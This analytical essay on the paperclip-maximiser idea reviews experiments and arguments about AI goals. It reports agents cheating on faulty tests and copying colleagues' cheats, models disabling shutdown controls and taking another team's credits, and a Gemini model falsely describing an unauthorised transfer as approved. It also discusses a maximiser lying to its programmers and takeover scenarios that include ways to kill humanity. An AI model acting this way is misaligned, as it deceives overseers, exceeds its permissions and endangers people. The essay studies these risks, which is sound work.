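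This is good evidence for one part of the proxy route, because training on one thing changed a model's conduct in ways the developers had not intended. But the link to the model's earlier activity suggests that narrow training partly brings out tendencies the model already had. Those tendencies would come mostly from human text, which contains plenty of cruelty and deceit. A model that is nasty about many subjects is also unlike a paperclip maximiser, which would have no malice.

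### Cheating to pass a test

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on it with 20,111 AI agents, each a copy of a language model working on a task. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the answer the faulty test required, which the instructions forbade.

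When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who weren't given it.

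Seeing a colleague cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

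Many of these agents copied a cheat that they could see had been rejected, which an agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to do. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The sentence about acceptance does support the view that the agents would do anything for a passing grade, since it showed the agents what would earn one. Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying, that an accepted cheat works as permission and that any cheat supplies a method. An agent stuck on an impossible test may simply use the only working code in front of it.

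Cheating carried over to new work only to a limited extent. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. The figure fell from 70 to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

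Nobody retrained the agents during these experiments, so the same model was honest or dishonest depending on what it had just read. A final goal should be steadier than that. A paperclip maximiser would still want paperclips even if the agents around it were making something else. The experiments can't rule out a deeper wish for reward, because an agent had nothing more to gain once the test had passed. An AI that wanted ever higher scores for their own sake would closely resemble a paperclip maximiser, since a high score is hardly worth more than a paperclip.

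### Money, access and staying switched on

Instrumental convergence implies that present AIs would try to get resources and avoid being shut down if they had unlimited goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to do this. Its benchmark has 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself, hacking and pretending to be aligned.

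*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3, through its training, using saved versions that its developers had released. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to favour answers that people or other models preferred, and finally to solve problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, through reinforcement learning. Another AI, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained the worrying kind of reasoning.

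The smaller OLMo-3 model gave such responses in 25 per cent of the scenarios after the imitation stage. The rate rose to 38 per cent after training on preferences and to 46 per cent at step 200 of reinforcement learning. It then fell to 22 per cent at step 800 and 12 per cent in the finished model. The researchers compared only two versions of a larger OLMo-3 model, and the rate fell from 36 per cent after imitation to 22 per cent at the end of training.

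The fall is better established than the peak. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the finished model's responses but only 55 per cent at step 200. Some of the scenarios are also leading. In one, the model is asked how it would deal with climate sceptics at a conference and invited to include steps that people might not immediately notice. The researchers also capped response length, which could have lowered the later scores if later versions of the model used more of the limit for preliminary reasoning.

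Alparslan and colleagues point out that solving mathematics problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources or stay switched on. They accept that the finished model may only have become less likely to express reasoning about these goals. Their result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek more power, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded a model for running a business over several years, where money and influence would help.

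In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what models do rather than what they write about, using ten models as remote assistants in seven realistic computer tasks. In one task, the budget for a cloud service was about to run short. The assistant could cut its use of the service and ask for an extension, or it could break the rules and take credits from another team. In other tasks, it could disable the controls that were about to shut down its machine or its training run.

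The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Models broke the rules in 4 of 210 runs when the honest route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

When the shortcut was allowed, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped with the task and in less than 1 per cent if it didn't. An agent with an unlimited goal of its own, such as a paperclip maximiser, would seek spare credits or a longer life whether or not the task required them. These models mostly sought such things to finish the task. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers could confirm from the transcripts, the model tried the official route first.

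Some of the models then gave false reports. One Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues nevertheless found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users. The test tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, so an AI with a long-term plan would have had little to gain from breaking the rules. Models clearly mentioned being in a test in only 11 transcripts, but the researchers can't tell how often a model suspected it and didn't write it down.

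### Consistent errors and scattered ones

An AI that pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models do. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

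Suppose a machine is meant to cut wire into 10-centimetre lengths. If it always cuts 12 centimetres, its bias is 2, its average squared error is 4, and its incoherence is 0. If it cuts 8 centimetres half the time and 12 the other half, the error is still 4, but the average length is right and the incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 10 and 14, the error is 8, half from bias and half from variance, so the incoherence is 0.5. A powerful squiggle maximiser would be as consistent as the machine that always cuts 12 centimetres, but it would make the wrong thing altogether.

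Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more scattered its errors were. This could have been because hard problems take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Errors were clearly more scattered in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

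The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered or more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their scattered error (variance), which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a wrong goal.

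This can be reconciled with *Utility Engineering*, in which larger models had more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues averaged one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues studied the variation that averaging removes, often over long tasks. A model could have stable preferences on average and still act on them erratically. Larger models in the first study objected more firmly to changes in their values, but when researchers in the second repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time.

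Scattered errors are reassuring about paperclip maximisers only if they persist in AIs powerful enough to take over. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, and Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce it too, although an AI usually can't undo its actions in the world. A more serious limitation is that their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the rewards used in training matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers trained a very capable AI on a badly chosen reward, the scatter would shrink but the error in the reward would remain. The AI would then consistently pursue the wrong thing, as in titotal's story about the share price.

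### Models that don't stop

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested directly for runaway maximising. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, managed simple quantities described in text. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps and saw the effects and rewards of its choice after each step.

In one task the model had to keep a quantity close to 100 while random changes pushed it up and down, as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each step the model could add to the quantity or wait. It earned a point for each unit it added, but if the quantity was more than 10 away from its target, it lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Both models did this well. When the researchers gave them two such quantities to manage, both often let one climb far above its target.

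In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly, but from step 31 it added 15 units to one of the two quantities, then 20, 25 and 30, and by step 99 it was adding 325. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the other finished 3 above. At step 99 the model gained 325 points for adding and lost 109,840 for the overshoot, so it can't have been maximising its total reward.

In another task, the model had ten units to divide between two totals at each step, with diminishing returns as either total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was putting all ten into one total, and it did so until the end. Under the task's rules, its final ten units earned about 0.9 points, but they would have earned about 6.3 in the neglected total. It was also losing 460 points a step because the totals were unbalanced.

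*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. The runs in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, fit that description, since the models often handled the task well for dozens of steps before going wrong. The paper reports that they usually didn't recover afterwards. An explicit hint about balancing the two totals helped a good deal, but some runs still failed.

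Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures are more than incoherence because they follow the pattern of a runaway optimiser. They consider four explanations. The models might be copying their own recent actions. They might default to assuming that more is better when they are uncertain. Their training might have simply added different rewards together, which often makes it best to pursue one and ignore the rest. Or long repetition might disturb a model's internal state, somewhat as boredom or fatigue affects a person.

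Copying seems the best explanation of the most dramatic run, in which GPT-4o mini's additions went up in fives, as if it were continuing a number series. The rules set no upper limit on additions, so a system that wanted to maximise the quantity could have entered an enormous number straight away. In another run, GPT-4o mini's additions went back down one at a time from 10 to 3, while the quantity was more than 200 above its target. Claude 3.5 Haiku's run is harder to interpret, because the model used all ten units every time, as a maximiser would, but a model that copied its last answer would have done the same.

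The researchers describe selected runs and don't report how often the models failed. Both models date from 2024, and some runs succeeded throughout. If copying causes the failures, better models may not have the problem, but if the cause is training on simple sums, a more capable model might pursue its single objective further. Repeating the tests on current models, with no cap on what they could add, would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that was really maximising should jump to a huge number at once.

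The tasks also gave the models no way to acquire money, deceive anyone or prevent the researchers from ending the run. The models in *Instrumental Choices* had such opportunities, and most of them ignored extra resources that didn't help with the task. A paperclip maximiser would need both to want something without limit and to be able to plan how to get it, and no system in these experiments showed anything like that combination.

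## Whether the goal would survive reflection and competition

An AI that wanted paperclips today might not want them in a thousand years. Bostrom argues that it would refuse to change its goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had. His argument applies only to an agent with one clear top goal, and only to changes the agent itself decides to make.

Current AI systems probably don't meet the first condition. An agent with several wants and no fixed ranking among them can give one up for the sake of the others, as a person may give up a career for a family. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal because he hoped to make a friendly goal permanent, but developers don't build language models that way.

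In his 2012 paper, Bostrom adds that keeping the same goal may matter more to a software agent than survival. A maximiser that could copy itself would lose little if one copy stopped running, as long as the others still wanted paperclips. He also lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change its goal. It might want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Storing part of its goal might take more resources than that part was likely to be worth. Other agents might be able to see its goal and treat it better if the goal were different. A pure paperclip maximiser has no wishes about its own character, but it could still have to deal with other agents.

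### Seeing that the goal is pointless

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that because a superintelligence by definition far exceeds people in virtually every domain, it would far exceed them in ethical reasoning. In their view, it would therefore see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and choose a better goal.

The usual answer is that an AI could know this and not care. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a person arguing with a maximiser that is about to turn them into paperclips. The person could point out a mistake in the AI's arithmetic, but no argument about the value of a human life would help unless it showed that sparing them would eventually lead to more paperclips. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands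 them, but replies that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them fully.

The philosopher Nick Land objects to Bostrom's picture without appealing to morality. He thinks the only final goals that last are those usually seen as means to other ends, above all intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, defends a version of this view. It accepts that an intelligent AI needn't be kind, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. But it denies that an AI that kept reflecting on and improving itself would stay bound to a crude goal left over from training. To keep that goal, the AI would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every revision of its understanding of physics, refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and go on treating paperclips as an end in themselves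 after working out that it wanted them by accident.

That last discovery seems less important than the essay suggests. A parent who learns that natural selection explains their love for their children usually goes on loving them. Learning where a goal came from gives an agent a reason to drop it only if the agent already wants its goals to have a respectable origin, and a paperclip maximiser wants only paperclips.

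The essay makes a more interesting argument from human history, which is that goals become broader as intelligence grows. Evolution gave people a taste for status and for exploring the next valley, and these tastes led them to build rockets and study abstract mathematics. The argument fairly describes vague human drives, but people never had the single, exact goal that Bostrom's argument requires. Human history is better evidence about an AI with a loose collection of habits, which might well outgrow a liking for paperclips.

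Land also describes a case that Bostrom's argument doesn't easily settle. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee, because only someone who has taken it could follow the reasoning. Gandhi then can't compare the results of keeping his values with the results of changing them. Land thinks Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else or refuse to think further.

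But Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent. A maximiser could give the pill to an isolated copy of itself and check whether the copy still wanted paperclips, though a clever copy might lie. An AI that was not yet very capable might be unable to design such a test, so its goal would be most at risk early on, while developers were also still retraining it.

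### Tampering with the count

A maximiser needs some internal record of how many paperclips exist. Miller and colleagues call this record a "utilometer", and consider an AI that finds it can raise the count by editing the record instead of making paperclips. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that stimulated the brain's pleasure centres through wires. An AI that did it might leave its factory idle, believing or pretending that it had made a trillion paperclips.

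Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that wanted paperclips would not falsify its record of how many it had made. It would judge that plan by the number of real paperclips it expected to result, and a false record would lead to bad decisions about wire and factories. If an AI did edit the record, they conclude, people had misidentified its goal. It had wanted a high number in the record all along, and had made paperclips only because that used to be the easiest way to raise the number.

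This defends the argument for goal preservation, but partly by definition, since anyone can redescribe an AI that abandons paperclips as one that never wanted them. It also leaves open which of the two goals training would produce. If developers rewarded an AI based on a counter on the factory wall, an AI that wanted clips and one that wanted a high reading would behave the same way until they could tamper with the counter.

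An AI that wanted only a high reading could still be dangerous. If it had set the reading to its maximum and expected it to stay there whatever happened, it would have no reason to prefer one action to another and might do nothing. But if it wanted the reading to stay high for as long as possible, it would have reason to guard the counter against power cuts, repair crews and eventually the death of the sun, and would need resources much as a paperclip maximiser does.

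### Changing the goal to make a bargain

Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that changes its own goal to make more paperclips. When it reaches roughly human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was strong enough. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This should lead to more paperclips than keeping its original goal and being switched off.

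Other people now have reason to fear the AI, because it cares only about its programmers. So it rewrites its goal again, giving a third of the weight to paperclips, a third to the programmers and a third to the flourishing of humanity. It also simplifies the code so that people can check the change. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for hidden mechanisms its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal.

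It makes sense for an AI to rewrite its goal only if it expects the change to produce more of what it originally wanted, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its goal. If they can't see any of it, the AI would do better to keep its goal and lie. People can't yet read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings, so lying might be better for an early maximiser. A reputation for honesty could sometimes serve the same purpose as a rewritten goal, but Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is worth less if an agent can change what it wants at any time.

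Miller and colleagues think that whether an AI keeps its goal depends on how much competition it faces. An AI with no serious rivals keeps its goal, and one with a few powerful rivals changes it somewhat. At the end of their story, thousands of AIs from different civilisations compete and can barely survive, and each can gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal. The survivors end up with almost the same goal, in which the former maximiser gives paperclips only a small percentage of the weight.

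### Losing to machines that copy themselves better

Competition could also eliminate paperclip making without any AI choosing to change its goal. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, distinguishes two reasons for expecting AIs to seek power and their own survival. One is instrumental convergence. The other is that natural selection, which can act on software as well as on living things, may favour AIs that seek them.

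Arun describes how this might happen among paperclip-making machines with no central authority. One machine puts slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into paperclips, and another saves material by making smaller clips. Their descendants become more common, and eventually paperclip making is a leftover habit that no longer helps them. A participant in an older online discussion concluded more generally that a paperclip maximiser could not survive among competitors and would have to be a singleton, a single agent with no rivals able to check it.

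Suppose two lineages of machines start with equal resources and are equally good at turning resources into more machines. One spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips in each generation and reinvests the other 99 per cent, while its rival reinvests everything. After n generations, the first lineage's resources as a fraction of its rival's are

0.99ⁿ

The fraction falls to a half after about 69 generations and to a thousandth after about 690. If a generation took a century, the fall to a thousandth would take about 69,000 years, which is very short compared with the time needed to settle a galaxy. Spending less only delays the result. At 0.1 per cent, the fraction would take about 693 generations to halve.

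The same calculation applies within a single lineage. If one machine in a million stopped making paperclips and passed the change on to its copies, its descendants would match the rest in number after about 1,375 generations.

The paperclip makers can keep growing even as their share shrinks. If fully reinvested resources doubled in each generation, the lineage that made paperclips would be half the size of its rival after 69 generations, but still about 300 billion billion times larger than when it started. It would be in danger of disappearing once the two lineages ran out of unclaimed matter and began to take it from each other.

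Competition of this kind works against any goal that diverts resources from competing, whether or not the goal is worth having. A lineage that used 1 per cent of its resources for music or for caring for the old would lose ground just as quickly. The winners might want nothing except to make more of themselves, which could be as empty a goal as paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that intelligence will win, because it helps in every environment. A reader replied that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple programs that needed few resources to copy themselves and changed quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The author answered that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Both outcomes seem possible, and neither follows from natural selection alone.

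### Making no paperclips until later

The calculation assumes that the maximiser makes paperclips as it expands, which would be a poor plan. A maximiser that planned far ahead would reinvest everything and start making clips only when there was nothing left to claim. Until then, the 0.99 in the formula would be 1, so the maximiser's resources would stay equal to its rival's and selection couldn't favour the rival.

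If the score counts how long each clip lasts, waiting reduces what each clip adds to it. Suppose clips could last until 100 billion years from now, and waiting 10 billion years gave the maximiser a thousand times as much matter. Each clip would last a tenth less time, but there would be a thousand times as many, so the total score would be 900 times higher.

The maximiser would also have to carry its goal with it. A self-copying spacecraft already needs engines, fuel, tools and a great deal of technical knowledge, and an instruction to make paperclips at the end would add almost nothing. If the extra load slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a rival without it over a journey of 10 billion light years. Neighbouring stars are usually several light years apart, so luck would matter far more. In an endless universe even this handicap would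 eventually decide the race, but the expansion of space puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could keep up with one that wanted only to spread.

This largely answers the claim that a maximiser must lose to machines that care only about copying themselves. It is less convincing about what happens after the expansion. A maximiser that turned its factories and weapons into clips could be an easy target for a neighbour that had kept its own. The maximiser would have to hold back enough for defence, and if the danger never passed, it might have to hold back nearly everything. The goal would then survive for billions of years and produce hardly any paperclips. But attacks across interstellar distances would be slow and take a lot of resources, so a modest defence might be enough.

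### Copying errors and rogue machines

If a goal had no effect on behaviour for billions of years, selection would neither remove it nor protect it. If a copying error damaged the instruction about paperclips, the machine would expand as well as before and pass the damage on to its copies.

Suppose that each time a machine copies itself, there is a one in a million chance that an error makes the copy lose the goal. After 10,000 generations, about 1 per cent of the machines would have lost it. If each machine instead kept three separate records of the goal and followed any two that agreed, an error would get through only if at least two records failed at once. The chance of that would be about three in a trillion per generation, so after 10,000 generations about three machines in a hundred million would have lost the goal. Living things can't easily protect their genes this well, so biological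 evolution is a poor guide to how quickly a digital goal would change.

Exact copying protects only the written goal. A maximiser that built smarter successors would have to make sure they understood the goal the same way and still cared about it. Human developers face a similar problem with AI, though the maximiser would know more about its own design. It could avoid the problem by never improving its machines, but a rival that improved its own might then overtake it.

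Arun thinks some machines would go wrong even under a central controller. The controller's machines might cooperate as closely as the cells of a body, but errors would turn some of them into something like a cancer. The controller would destroy many of these rogue machines and tolerate others when hunting them used more resources than they took. The survivors could become better at hiding, and a small ecosystem might develop inside the larger system. Arun compares this with one theory of the origin of viruses, in which pieces of a cell's genetic material escaped and began to copy themselves.

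How many rogue machines a controller would tolerate depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a rogue machine uses a tonne of steel a year, and destroying it would take 50 tonnes. If it never copied itself, the controller could leave it alone for decades. But if the rogues doubled in number every year, they would have used 63 tonnes within six years, and the controller should have destroyed the first one at once. Rogues would be worth ignoring only if their number stayed small, in which case they would hardly reduce the number of paperclips.

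### What a single ruler would have to do

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the strongest counterexample to its argument is a maximiser that wins early and then prevents any rival from arising. Such an AI's goal wouldn't need to keep doing well in competition. The essay answers that staying in power would take constant intelligence, since the AI would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. This would use a lot of resources, but a ruler with no rivals could spare them. The AI could also use its intelligence to protect paperclips without coming to value intelligence more than paperclips.

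Distance would be a greater difficulty. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an order from one side would take about 100,000 years to reach the other, and no central office could run the galaxy day to day. A singleton of that size would have to consist of many local controllers that all had the same goal and could rely on one another to keep it. They would have no reason to compete over who made the clips, because a clip made anywhere would count equally for all of them. But if one region's goal changed, the others might not find out for thousands of years, so the arrangement would depend on copying the goal accurately from the start.

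A paperclip goal is therefore most likely to last in an AI that gets rid of its rivals early, copies its goal almost perfectly and can put off making clips as long as necessary. It is least likely to last in one of many evenly matched AIs that change quickly and have to show one another what they want. The AI industry, with several companies and frequent new models, looks more like the second situation, though one AI could still pull far ahead. It would not help people much if the goal eventually disappeared, because a maximiser that lost interest in paperclips a million years after taking over the solar system would already have used up the Earth.

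## What a paperclip maximiser would do to people and to the universe

A paperclip maximiser with one factory can make only as many clips as its wire and its owners allow. It could make far more if it controlled the world's steel mills, and still more if it controlled the solar system. Because it values each extra clip as much as the last, it would accept very poor odds of gaining that control. Suppose it could stay in its factory and make a trillion clips for certain, or try to take over the Earth and make none if it failed. The Earth's iron would make roughly 2 × 10²⁷ clips of one gram each, so the attempt would produce more clips on average even if its chance of success were one in a quadrillion. The maximiser could usually expect to make even more by behaving well until its chances improved.

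This conclusion is easy to reach because we know the maximiser's goal. It is harder to say whether an AI would seek power if nobody knew its goal, as might happen when training goes wrong.

### Power as a means to unknown goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to make the idea exact in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated goal, which gives each outcome a score. Shuffling the scores among the outcomes produces an equally likely goal, no pattern of scores is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The agent has to choose between two situations, A and B. A could give it more power than B in several ways, and Tarsney proves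 a different result for each.

| A gives more power than B if | An agent with a random goal is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | more likely than not to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others, once the outcomes are relabelled | at least as likely to choose A as B |
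| A extends B's range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | more likely than not to choose A |

Relabelling lets us compare, say, control of one port in Norway with control of two ports in Chile. The results also cover survival. A destroyed agent can bring about only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power.

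Real choices rarely fit these definitions, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power that compares every pair of situations could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have a choice between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that would be happy with anything except one particular disaster prefers the first position. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. A paperclip maximiser is more like the latter agent, since nearly every possible future contains hardly any paperclips compared with the best one.

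The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which every such agent would like at least as much as any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of dominating everyone else. He thinks it is much less useful for AIs that share the world with many others, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. A paperclip maximiser doesn't value a quiet life, so only the risk would deter it from seeking power.

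An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents have to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. This describes people and a paperclip maximiser fairly well, since the maximiser would want iron for paperclips and people want it for other things, such as bridges.

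### Which AIs would go that far

David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people who worry about power-seeking AI tend to conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would actually pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. The worry depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

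He then examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which most later theorems of this kind build. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Being switched off is a state it can never leave. Across all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, at least as many favour a state with more options as favour one with fewer. Turner and colleagues take this to mean that most agents would resist being switched off, and conjecture that they would also gather resources at others' expense.

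Thorstad replies by imagining that the single switched-off state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there and stay, which would give us an easy solution to the danger. Someone could object that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, but they would then no longer be relying on the number of states.

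He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. His argument resembles Belrose and Pope's objection to counting possible goals, and it seems right.

None of this would protect anyone from a paperclip maximiser. There are no paperclips in Dreamland, and the maximiser doesn't care about old ladies, so concern for them can't outweigh its interest in wire. Thorstad describes one kind of serious misalignment as "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve so much of some goal that the gain outweighed the harm of disempowering humanity. An AI that valued clips linearly and also placed some fixed value on human freedom would fit this description, because enough clips would outweigh the freedom. Thorstad's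 objections give reason to doubt that many AIs would be like this, but they don't weaken the prediction about the maximiser itself.

### Whether the maximiser would kill everyone

The commenter who thought paperclip maximisers were "not really that bad" also doubted that one would kill everybody, because killing people would gain it little and making the whole planet uninhabitable would be hard. After mining the iron near the Earth's surface, it might go into space for iron that was easier to reach.

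People would be a poor source of iron. An adult body contains about four grams, enough for four small clips. All eight billion of us would supply about 32,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in about nine minutes.

Another participant replied that the maximiser would have a better reason to kill people, which was that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. The commenter agreed that it might kill AI researchers, but said that tribes in the Amazon weren't going to build a superintelligence any time soon, and that nobody else could either once the maximiser had taken the iron out of our infrastructure. The other participant answered that the maximiser would be planning for a very long future, and that killing everyone would take less effort than working out who was dangerous and watching the rest for thousands of years.

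The commenter replied that a small chance of a rival doesn't justify spending unlimited resources to prevent it, especially a rival "presumably built out of twigs". The maximiser's choice of method would therefore depend on the resources each one required. If it could kill everyone by releasing a gas into the atmosphere, it would. If it was dismantling the cities anyway, it could pick out the dangerous people with little extra effort. If it dug up all the land in search of ore, some people might survive at sea.

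These arguments concern the first few years or centuries. The commenter conceded that the maximiser would eventually run out of reasonable sources of material and turn to silly ones, including people. On Yudkowsky's definition, a maximiser never has enough clips, so even if it left for better iron elsewhere, it could come back or leave machines behind to use up what remained.

The commenter also pointed out that a very patient maximiser might not start with the Earth. The iron here will still be available later, whereas matter that falls into a black hole is almost entirely lost. Such a maximiser might leave at once to keep matter out of black holes, and make its paperclips after the last stars had formed. But it would be leaving behind a planet full of free resources, and the commenter accepted that destroying the Earth first might make sense, to prevent a rival from arising.

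In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives other reasons why any AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. He roughly recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. An AI could use that energy to develop a little faster and reach some galaxies before the expansion of space carried them out of range. It could use both the Earth and the asteroids rather than choosing between them. It could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and letting the planet freeze.

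A maximiser would have a strong reason to mine the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Only about 0.1 per cent of that mass is iron, but this is still roughly a thousand times as much iron as the Earth contains.

### What it would cost to spare people

A powerful AI would give up very little by sparing people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give you $77, and that an AI's ability to spare the sunlight is likewise no reason to expect it to do so.

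People might not be able to keep their sunlight by offering to trade for it. Economics shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours for the same amount of food. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. If the stronger country could take the weaker one's land and produce more with it than it gained from trading, it would be better off without its neighbour. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

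Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same small numbers. In a reply to Soares's essay, he guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI's industry, probably by about a month. When the AI has so little to gain or lose, even a tiny preference about people, for or against, should decide whether it spares them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, and doubts anyone can be confident that an AI would not care about us at all.

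He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide who got most of the resources. A weak AI might also kill people during the takeover because it couldn't control them any other way.

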